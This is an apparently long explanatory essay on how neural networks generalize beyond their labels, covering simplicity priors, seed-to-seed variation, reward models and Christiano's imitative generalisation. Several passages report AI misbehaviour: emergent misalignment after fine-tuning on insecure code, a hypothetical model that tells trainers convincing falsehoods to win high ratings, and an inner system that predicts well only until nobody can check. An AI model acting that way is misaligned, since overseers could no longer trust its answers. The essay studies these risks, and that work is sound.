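One case in the Boolean experiments supports them. In a smaller version with five input bits and 16 labelled rows, Mingard and colleagues used a target whose labels repeat 1001. It is simple by their measure, but it never came up in 100 million random draws of the weights, and even the *σ* = 1 network didn't generalize very well on it. The network did worse than chance on the parity function, which depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. Both functions are easy to describe in English. With seven bits and 100 labelled rows, the network learned both well. When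 simplicity and prior probability lead to different predictions, the prior seems to predict what the network does.

This suggests the best reply to the objection, which is to drop the word "simplicity" and talk about *P(f)*. The earlier bound with a prior is a theorem about that. With the network's own prior and *m* random labelled inputs, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − *δ* that any function that fits the labels has an error rate of at most

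*(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m*

The bound covers a single function, and the prior doesn't depend on anybody's choice of language, because one can estimate it by drawing random weights. If a network trained on 64 labels returns a function with a prior of one in a million, then with *δ* at 0.01 its error rate is at most 29 per cent. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally probable, the bound would be 146 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

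Random guessing gives an intuition for why this works. If random weights compute the target function once in a million draws, a guesser will try about a million functions before finding it. Pakman and colleagues describe work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues that therefore treats the guesser as if it had a hypothesis class of about a million functions, however many the network can represent. By the formula for finite classes, about 1,842 labels would be enough for an error rate of 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

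Sterkenburg and colleagues respond that the strength of such a bound depends on how well the prior matches the task. The theorem holds for every prior, even one chosen to favour absurd functions. It gives a strong guarantee only if the prior makes the function that produced the labels, or one close to it, reasonably probable. Otherwise, the network has to return an improbable function to fit the labels, and the bound is useless.

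This seems right, and Mingard and colleagues would probably accept much of it. They write in the preprint that any justification of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer simpler explanations, must rest on some prior knowledge of the problem. But the reply still replaces a vague claim about simplicity with a quantity that researchers can measure and, as the *σ* = 8 network shows, change. They can also check the match once they have the labels. If the network can fit all the labels with a probable function, they have good reason to expect low error on further samples from the same source, even if they cannot explain why the match exists.

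Explaining the match depends partly on where the labels come from. One proposal is that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to believe, and they point out that it would be circular to infer that the world is simple from the success of machine learning and then use that simplicity to explain the success. A second proposal is that people make the data simple when they decide what to record and how to sort it, even if nobody puts the patterns in by hand.

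The second proposal is especially plausible for labels like dog breeds, which are categories that people invented and can teach one another with a modest number of examples. A network that prefers compact rules may generalize better on such labels than on an arbitrary division of photographs into 100 groups. If so, people contribute to the model's generalization by choosing the categories as well as by labeling the photographs. Their choice of categories would explain why the network's preference works, although people still wouldn't be the source of that preference.

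The match can also fail in a way that can't be detected from the labels. If every labelled husky is standing on snow, the rule about white pixels may be more probable under the network's prior than the rule about wolf-like dogs. Both rules fit the labels, and the bound can hold for both because both are accurate on photographs from that source. Mingard and colleagues mention this problem, called shortcut learning, as a case where a preference for simple functions does harm. A stronger preference makes the network return the white-pixel rule more reliably.

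## Trained systems that share labels but generalize differently

Mingard and colleagues deliberately weakened a small network's preference. Training a network twice also changes the learner slightly, because a random number generator usually sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The *random seed* is the number that starts this generator. Two training runs that differ only in their seed share their labels, architecture and optimizer, so the labels cannot explain a difference between the resulting models.

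### Copies that differ only in their random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet photographs, using a different random seed each time. On new ImageNet photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

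D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training source. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training source and the intended use. In one such conflict, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink helped predict the labels, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse in testing, and every well-trained copy should have the same fault. Under underspecification, a sound rule and a shortcut score equally well on the training source, so different copies may learn different rules. Wide differences between copies are therefore evidence of underspecification.

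The spread was even wider among language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, an early language model that Google had trained on a large body of text, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies learned from the same labelled sentence pairs, and only the order of the pairs and the starting weights of a small final layer varied. On new pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two models gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average.

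McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs where matching words are misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0 to 66 per cent depending on the seed, with an average of 19 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The seed made little difference on some other constructions, where all the models failed. No model scored above 4 per cent on passive sentences, where it had to recognise that "the student was stopped by the doctor" doesn't imply "the student stopped the doctor".

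The successful models also seem to have learned a different method from the rest. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these 100 models by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that used sentence structure and those that treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words lay in separate basins of the training error. This means, roughly, that gradually blending the weights of one kind into those of the other produces worse models along the way.

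Some apparent seed effects are noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a single task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 for an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences between its runs were mostly real. Sampling noise also can't plausibly explain a range of 66 points.

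The problem also occurs in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that researchers trained to reason in Greek, repeating one configuration with three seeds. Its results varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tried. Yet all three copies scored a perfect 1.00 for reasoning in Greek, and their reasoning stayed within 132 to 152 words. Presumably the training examples showed the language and length directly, while answering a new problem correctly required more generalization. Three runs is a small sample, and the model sends each input through only some of its parts, which may make it unusually sensitive to the seed.

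Many published comparisons cannot show whether models trained on the same labels generalize differently from one random seed to another, because they use only one seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites an analysis of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

### What pretraining settles before the labels arrive

All of McCoy's models had the same pretraining, the earlier training on broad data that comes before a task's own labels. Engineers then *fine-tune* the pretrained model, training it further on a labelled set that, for language models, is far smaller. McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models would have varied even more if they had redone the pretraining too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five BERTs with different seeds, fine-tuned each 20 times, and found that reliance on gender stereotypes varied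 with the seed at both stages.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, ran a much larger version of this experiment in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The pretraining text identified each city only by a code and consisted of statements such as the distance between two cities, so the model had to infer where the cities were. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their seed, then fine-tuned them to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalization test mixed cities from the two groups.

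The labels were exact and identical for every model. The median model answered 89 per cent of new questions of the familiar kind correctly. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5 per cent band. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except for models near the borderline of generalizing at all.

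To find out why, Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into a model's internal activity. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 per cent, but stayed at 17 when the coordinates were shuffled. They then trained the internal activity of two weak models to resemble that of a strong one, which brought their accuracy to 28 and 27 per cent. Training the weak models instead to reproduce the strong one's outputs on the pretraining text did not help. They agreed with it more often on the most likely next symbol (83 to 84 per cent of the time, up from 81), but scored about 7 per cent on the mixed questions. A model can therefore copy another's outputs more closely without generalizing as that model does.

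Fine-tuning also did not reliably repair gaps left by pretraining. Some models' pretraining data contained no statement connecting the Americas to the rest of the world. When Yang and Park supplied the missing connections during fine-tuning, none of the 25 runs generalized.

These are tiny models in an invented world, and Yang and Park could not identify which property makes an internal map good. They found a similar spread in Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining seeds at each size. After learning made-up facts about where people live and which country each city is in, the models had to combine two facts they had never seen combined. Accuracy ranged across seeds from 21 to 32 per cent at 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 per cent at 410 million.

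Different seeds give different results from the same pretraining text. Companies also use different text and different architectures, which might matter more. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. They finetuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions with answers, using three seeds for each of the four combinations. They scored every model on every bias and measured how far apart the models' lists of scores were.

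| Models compared | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Grouped by instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |

Models with the same base were about 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4 per cent for models with the same instruction data. The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, and the comparison supports ranking it above instruction data. But the groups overlap heavily, so the base model leaves a lot unexplained. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, and the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the pretraining text.

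### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Many chatbots learn from human preferences through a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score. In the usual method, labellers choose the better of two replies, and training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring reply 2 to reply 1 is

*σ(r₂ − r₁)*, where *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

A reply that scores 2 points more than another should be preferred about 88 per cent of the time. The chatbot then trains to produce replies with high scores, so the reward model has to score many replies that no labeller has seen.

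In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. The standard deviation of their accuracy on new comparisons of summaries or chatbot replies was at most 0.8 points. The researchers then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 16 replies. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds selected different replies more than half the time, at every size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

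The two results are compatible because two reward models can usually agree on which of two ordinary replies is better and still disagree about the best of 16 good ones. Optimizing for a high score also favours any reply that the reward model overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarization model to score highly on one of the reward models. As training moved its summaries away from those the labellers had judged, the reward models' rankings of them agreed less and less, especially between models with different pretraining seeds.

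Averaging several reward models reduced the problem, and it worked better when the models had different pretraining seeds. It could not correct mistakes that all the models made, such as giving a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. These mistakes may come from the labellers, or from the architecture or pretraining text that the models shared. An experiment that varies only the seed can't separate these causes.

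Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preferences. The Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest.

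More broadly, Llama reward models ranked words about personal achievement higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked words about relationships higher. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, a medium-sized difference. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models, including versions with no instruction training. When they trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, the gap appeared again. They call it "surprisingly durable" across different sources and amounts of preference data.

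One-word answers to sweeping questions are probably rare in preference data, so the labels should have little influence on this test. It doesn't show that the two families disagree much about ordinary replies. In earlier work that Christian and colleagues cite, the choice of base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variation between the reward models' rankings of words. That is a lot for something that was never meant to affect the rankings, but most of the variation has other causes.

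The base model also affects the chatbot a second time. In the ideal version of this training, the finished chatbot gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* with probability

*π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(βr(x, y)) / Z*

where *π_base* is the probability before training, *β* sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a base model is four times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and that *β* is 1. If the reward model scores "Love" 1 point higher, the ratio falls from 4 to 4/*e*, or about 1.5, and "Freedom" is still the likelier answer. So even a reward model that matched the labellers perfectly would leave some of the base model's preferences in the chatbot.

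Reward models may also give higher scores to text that resembles their own base model's output. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a slight but statistically significant effect, which remained in comparisons between reward models with the same source of training data.

### Fine-tuning effects that go beyond the labels

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the labels. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this.

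In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. The labels were essentially the same in both cases, so bad code alone cannot explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had already associated secretly sabotaging someone's program with a generally malicious character, and that fine-tuning made this character more likely. The strength of the effect also varied between base models.

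Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, studied labels that came from another model. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it produce lists of numbers, filtered the lists, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although its training data never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

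Suppose a toy model of this mechanism has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its answer to a number question is *a + b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. The teacher has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its answer is 1. The student starts with both numbers at 0 and trains only on that answer. Gradient descent raises *a* and *b* equally until they add up to 1, so *b* ends at 0.5 and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls. If a different student's liking for owls depends only on a third number that doesn't affect its answer, that student can learn the same answer and its liking for owls won't change.

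Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a single small training step, provided the student and teacher start from the same weights. Yang and Park point out that the need for shared starting weights fits their own finding that copying a strong model's outputs did not help models with different seeds. A person who labels data doesn't share a neural network's starting weights, so there is no obvious way for a labeller's unstated traits to reach a model through this mechanism.

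In the extreme case, the training signal contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained language models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In one version, rewards were given at random instead of for correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models improved little or not at all with random rewards.

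Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened Qwen's existing, useful habit of working through problems by writing computer code. They think a detail of the training algorithm favoured responses that were already likely, whatever the rewards were. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that the test questions had been in Qwen's pretraining data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6 per cent of the questions word for word, but it completed none from a newer test. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped and random ones did not.

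The contamination critique greatly weakens the case that random rewards improve reasoning. Contamination wouldn't make the rewards responsible for the gain on MATH-500, since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Whether Qwen was recalling answers or using a better method, it must have learned those answers or that method before it was trained on random rewards.

### Whether enough diverse data makes learners agree

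Eric Jang argued in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) that large amounts of diverse data matter more for generalization than clever biases built into a model. If so, the choice between competent learners should matter less as the data grow. Huh and colleagues went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and proposed that large networks are converging on a shared internal representation of the world, even if some train on images and others on text.

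Huh and colleagues measured how closely two networks agree by checking whether the same items are close neighbours in both. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, which supports their view. But the highest agreement they found was about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they acknowledged that it is unclear how strong a match this is.

The photographs in the D'Amour study provide a more direct test. Besides the ResNet-50 copies, which were trained only on ImageNet, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

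| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate on every unfamiliar kind of image, and its copies agreed more often. Two ResNet-50 copies labelled 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs differently, compared with 25.3 per cent for two BiT copies. This is good evidence that more data and a larger model reduce disagreement, though the BiT copies also shared their pretrained weights, which would make them more alike anyway. Accuracy varied less between BiT copies than between ResNet-50 copies only for pixelated images. For altered contrast and ObjectNet, the spread was more than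 twice as large for BiT.

Repeated pretraining of language models also gives mixed results. According to a summary in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Pythia models trained with different seeds developed in broadly the same way, apart from some identifiable outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found two such outliers among nine additional runs at 410 million parameters, both with sudden jumps in error during training. Yet Yang and Park found large differences between Pythia seeds after fine-tuning, so models that seem alike in pretraining can still generalize differently afterwards.

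Making models larger has not removed the differences either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences between reward models persisted up to 3 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues compared every pairing of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than the Gemma model did, and the gap generally grew with size. Nobody appears to have published a test that repeats the pretraining of a model as large as today's leading ones, because each run is so expensive.

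A result from statistics helps to explain when more data should make learners agree. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a theory by Sumio Watanabe to an idealized learner that weighs solutions by Bayes' rule. Each solution has an average loss *ℓ* on the *n* training examples and a complexity *λ*, which is lower if a wider range of weights gives nearly the same result. For large *n*, the logarithm of the odds in favour of solution 1 over solution 2 is approximately

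*n(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) ln n*

Suppose solution 1 looks for white pixels and solution 2 looks for wolf-like dogs. If every husky is on snow, both rules have the same loss and the first term is zero. If the white-pixel rule's complexity is lower by 20, the log odds in its favour are about 138 after 1,000 photographs and 276 after a million. More photographs of the same kind therefore make the learner more confident in the wrong rule.

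Suppose 1 per cent of the photographs show huskies on grass, and the white-pixel rule's loss is higher by 3 on each of those. The first term becomes −0.03*n*, which grows much faster than the second. The dog rule becomes more probable after about 5,800 photographs, of which only about 58 show grass. Real networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows why Jang's argument depends so heavily on the word "diverse". More data will lead learners to agree on a question if some of the data bear on it.

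### Human influence outside the labels

Base models differ in their pretraining data, but people wrote most of it. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and later models learned from large parts of the web. The cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues traced to pretraining are human biases, and the models probably picked them up from human writing. A model's answer may therefore come from people even when it doesn't come from its labels.

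How much people's beliefs can explain the differences between models depends on the experiment. Yang and Park's 278 models had the same pretraining data and the same labels, so the differences between them can't reflect anybody's beliefs. The gap between Llama and Gemma is harder to attribute. Meta and Google chose and filtered their text differently, but they also made different decisions about architecture and training, so the gap may come partly from the people who wrote the text and partly from the engineers.

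The writers also weren't answering the labellers' questions. A novelist who invents a murderous robot is not recommending that a chatbot behave like it. If stories like that contributed to the malicious answers in the insecure-code experiment, the behaviour had a human source, but it wasn't what the writers wanted, and even less what the people who chose the training examples for a normal chatbot would want. Christiano's claim was about the beliefs of particular people who had studied a question and answered it. Influence from pretraining text is a much weaker connection to human judgement.

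If the pretraining text has largely determined a model's answer, hiring more careful labellers may do little to change it, and a different base model could work better. To separate the influence of the text's writers from that of the model's engineers, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on two bodies of text and fine-tune both models on the same labels. Itzhak and colleagues considered an experiment like this and rejected it as too costly.

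## Letting human beliefs guide the step to new kinds of cases

In Christiano's simple arrangement, people study the old cases and then label a random sample of the new ones. But the old set, D, might contain billions of examples, and a forecaster may only have time to read a few pages. Christiano's full proposal therefore gives people a text, Z, to read in place of D. For forecasting, Z might contain a few models for extending trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. A good Z would contain the lessons people would have drawn from D if they could have read it all.

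### A score for background assumptions

People answer two kinds of question about a candidate text. They judge how plausible Z is before anyone consults D, and they judge how likely an answer *y* is to a question *x* if everything in Z is true. Neither task makes them think about more than one example at a time. The engineers then look for the Z that maximizes

*log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)*

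*Prior(Z)* is the plausibility people assign to the text Z. The sum runs over every question *x* in D with its known answer *y*, and *f(y | x, Z)* is the probability people would assign to that answer if they accepted Z as true. By Bayes' rule, the total is the logarithm of the probability a person should assign to Z after seeing all of D, apart from a constant that is the same for every Z.

People can't answer billions of questions for every candidate text, so networks learn to imitate their judgements. Barnes calls this method *imitative generalisation* and describes its steps. Engineers collect people's judgements about a range of texts, and about sampled questions given those texts, and train networks to predict both. They then search for the text with the highest predicted score. As the search reaches new texts, they ask people about those too and retrain the networks, which might otherwise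 misjudge texts unlike the early ones. Finally, people use the winning text, Z\*, to answer a random sample of the new questions in D\*, and another network learns to imitate those answers and answers the remaining questions. In practice people would compare two texts or two answers, which is easier than stating a probability.

Every network in this procedure works on cases like the ones it was trained on, so the average-case guarantees for random samples apply to it. A person who has read Z\* makes the step from D to D\*.

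The commenter Charlie Steiner doubted that the facts would stay in the text Z, because the network *f* could itself learn about D and make a poor Z look good. Christiano replied that *f* is trained to predict what people would say given *x* and Z, not to get the answers in D right. If Z would mislead a person about a photograph, *f* has to predict the person's mistake. Knowledge about D can therefore raise the score only if it is written into Z, where people can read it.

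There is some disagreement over whether Z should be a single best hypothesis. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as one because it finds no other concrete reading, but Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty. In his example, Z states that R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. The first term of the score then measures how far Z's probabilities depart from people's initial ones. If they initially thought R0 was equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5, this statement would lower the score by log 4, or about 1.4.

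Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and neither her post nor Christiano's reports an experiment. In a 2021 interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, she said they had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", although the direction seemed right to her.

### The huskies in numbers

In Barnes's example, the labellers know what a dog breed is but have never learned which dogs are called huskies. One candidate text gives them the rule about white pixels (the snow rule), and another the rule about wolf-like dogs (the wolf rule). In her version both texts fit D equally well, so the one that people find more plausible scores higher, no matter how many photographs D contains.

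The outcome is less certain if the snow rule fits slightly better. Suppose people who assume the snow rule give the correct label for each photograph a probability of 0.99, while people who assume the wolf rule give it 0.98, perhaps because some malamutes look like wolves. Suppose also that people find the wolf rule 100,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. These numbers are invented to make the score easy to calculate.

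The wolf rule starts with a lead of ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each photograph reduces the lead by ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.0102 nats. After 1,000 photographs the lead has shrunk by 10.2 nats, so the wolf rule is still ahead. After 1,200 the total reduction is 12.2 nats, which puts the snow rule ahead. People would then be told to look for snow, and would do so when they labelled huskies on grass. The final network could imitate these people perfectly and still get the huskies wrong.

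The break-even point of about 1,134 photographs depends on how much less plausible a rule about snow is than a rule about dogs. Few people could say whether it is 10,000 or 100,000 times less plausible, and that tenfold difference moves the break-even point by 227 photographs. With billions of examples, a tiny difference in fit can outweigh even an enormous human preference.

A third text would avoid the mistake. It states that huskies are wolf-like dogs and that those in the first set of photographs all happened to be on snow. Anyone who assumes this can use the snow as a clue in D and ignore it in D\*, so the text fits D as well as the snow rule does. If people find it 50 times less plausible than the plain wolf rule, it is still 2,000 times as plausible as the snow rule and stays ahead of it for any number of photographs. It also overtakes the plain wolf rule after about 385 photographs.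 More data then do no harm, provided that the search considers the third text.

### Searching for the text

Searching for a good text may be difficult because gradient descent relies on small changes to a network's weights, and words can't be changed by small amounts. Christiano suggested having people write candidate texts, or propose changes to the current one, and training a network to imitate their proposals. The engineers could then search among that network's internal codes, which vary continuously and would each represent a text of the kind people write. He also pointed out that *f* needs to be accurate only for texts close to the current one.

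The search brings back some of the learner's influence, because the texts it can reach are in effect a hypothesis class. If it never reaches the third husky text, it will return one of the other two. Two teams could therefore consult the same people about the same photographs but give their labellers different instructions because they searched in different ways.

A strong search also tends to find texts that the imitating networks overrate, much as training a chatbot against a reward model tends to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Asking people again about each new Z should catch many of these mistakes, but it can't catch all of them unless people can judge the text, which becomes harder as texts get longer.

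### What looks right and what is true

Training a network directly on D would avoid this search, but Christiano gave two arguments that an ordinary network's inductive bias is dangerous.

One new kind of case is a question whose answer nobody can check. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. People can compare its predictions with what she says, and the model may well represent her thoughts to make those predictions. But people can't check an answer to "Is Alice happy?" in the same way. Christiano calls information *inaccessible* if people can't check it and the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right doesn't also provide it.

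Engineers could train the model to answer questions about Alice's feelings by rewarding answers that seem accurate. The model could succeed by translating its representation of her thoughts into words, which requires new machinery. It could also succeed by predicting which answer the trainers would rate most highly. This second method may need very little new machinery, since the model already predicts what people will say, and its ratings are at least as good as the first method's because it picks whichever answer would be rated highest.

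A false explanation might even convince people more than the true one. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. Its real reason is that Bob refuses every third day and today is one of those days. People may find it more convincing to hear, falsely, that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold.

If the two methods earn equal ratings, the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit of description, a method that takes 20 fewer bits is about a million times as probable, and equal ratings won't change that ratio. We can only guess whether pleasing the trainers has the shorter description in a large network. As a point against this, Christiano noted that a model that computes the truth and then what to say about it does more computation than one that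 just reports the truth. He called the whole argument informal.

Christiano expected that relying only on checkable facts would go badly. He compared it to running a company entirely by experiments on easily measured quantities. Such a company would let its code become impossible to maintain and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither loss would show up in its figures. AI systems that used inaccessible facts to pursue some goal of their own might outcompete people who couldn't use them.

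Christiano's other argument concerns learners that consider a huge range of programs and prefer short ones. He imagines a clumsy programming language in which every character must be written ten times. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language would take 10,000 in this one. But if an interpreter for the sensible language normally takes 200 characters, it would take 2,000 in the clumsy language. The hypothesis could then be added in its ordinary form, for a total of 3,000. The shortest explanation of the data therefore starts with an interpreter for a better language than the learner's own.

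Christiano thinks something similar could happen with agents. A system that can reason about which hypotheses are sensible has a better prior than a random program, so the learner may do best by finding such a system and letting it make the predictions. That system might predict well only to serve some other goal, and could stop once nobody was able to check. He considers it unclear how serious this problem is in practice. He proposes giving the original learner a prior so good that no system inside it could predict better by using a different one.

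Imitative generalisation is meant to help with both problems. If Z\* contains what a network would have learned about Alice, a person who has read it can say whether she is happy, and the final network only has to imitate that person. What looks right to that person should be much closer to the truth than what looks right to somebody who knows only what Alice said. But this requires Z\* to hold everything the network would have known.

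### When Z is too large to read

A few pages can't hold that much, so Christiano expected forecasts made with even the best short text to be worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on D. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests imagining that you could consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. Your answers would be better than anyone could give from memory and would still come from your own judgement.

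Christiano proposed letting Z grow to the size of a library and giving people AI help to use it. In *amplification*, a person breaks a question into smaller ones for AI assistants to answer, and engineers train new assistants to imitate the person and the old assistants working together. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and cite short passages from Z, and a person decides which answer is right. If Z were trillions of words long, it wouldn't have to be written out, because another network could produce any word of it on request.

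The commenter jon_crescent pointed out that the judge was now a person with AI assistants, which contain trained networks. If the assistants had learned on D and then helped with D\*, a network would still be generalizing to new kinds of cases. Christiano answered that one should train separate assistants for each set or train one group on both, and never use assistants trained only on D for D\*. The commenter accepted this. The assistants for D\* must therefore learn from people working on D\*, starting with people who have no help.

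jon_crescent accepted this, then asked why Z was necessary, since assisted people working on D\* could look things up in D directly. Christiano replied that they would still have to decide what to do with D, and would have to get as much out of it as ordinary machine learning does. Going back to billions of examples for every question is no substitute for having learned from them. jon_crescent found this compelling but not decisive.

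A more serious difficulty came up in the same exchange. The weights of an ordinary network trained on D already hold a compressed version of what can be learned from D, and Z has to be about as useful. Christiano therefore expected Z\* to be roughly the size of the network's weights. A billion weights, stored in two bytes each, take up as much space as about 330 million words of plain English. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take 11 years of full-time work, and many networks are far larger. Christiano's main reservation was that Z might also have to look a lot like the weights, in which case people couldn't understand it.

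By 2021 he no longer favoured a separate model that would write out everything the ordinary network knew. He thought Z would have to reflect the structure of that network itself. He also set aside the problem of limited reading time and first asked whether the idea could work for someone with plenty of time to study an object as large as the weights.

Barnes had already described a Z of this kind, a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears. She argues for it by imagining a blind person who has to label photographs. Instructions in words alone would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from the brightness of each pixel. With an annotated network, the person could read that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat were all active, and conclude that the dog was a husky.

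The notes have to be true, and the labels in D can't establish that. Someone could attach the note "husky detector" to the part that responds to snow, and the note would still match the label on every training photograph. Barnes relies on the human prior to prevent this. A person who saw that snow alone could set off the "husky detector" would reject the note as implausible.

She also suggests starting the search from a network trained on D in the usual way, so that it already has useful features. That would save a lot of effort, but the learner's own biases would then influence where the search begins. If the network has a good snow detector and a poor ear detector, people can reject a misleading note about the snow detector, but they can't get information about ears from the ear detector until further training improves it.

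Interpretability is the research field that tries to understand trained networks by inspecting their parts. Barnes compares her proposal with microscope AI, in which people study what a network has learned from its training data and then do the task themselves without running it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation may reduce to microscope AI if Z has to resemble the network's weights. The hard part would then be making the network intelligible, and the formula for Z would only define what counts as success.

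### Scoring Z one piece at a time

People might be able to use a huge Z without being able to estimate its prior probability. To label one photograph, a person needs only the passages in Z about dogs that resemble the one in the picture. But *Prior(Z)* is the probability that all of Z is true, and it is zero if any statement in Z is certainly false. In *Learning the smooth prior*, notes he wrote in January 2021 while working on safety at DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving argues that it is hard to see how people could estimate that probability.

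His example begins with four statements that mean nearly the same thing, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "A husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf". Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. If one is true, the others almost certainly are too, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding an unrelated statement, "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers the probability that all are true to about 0.81. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59.

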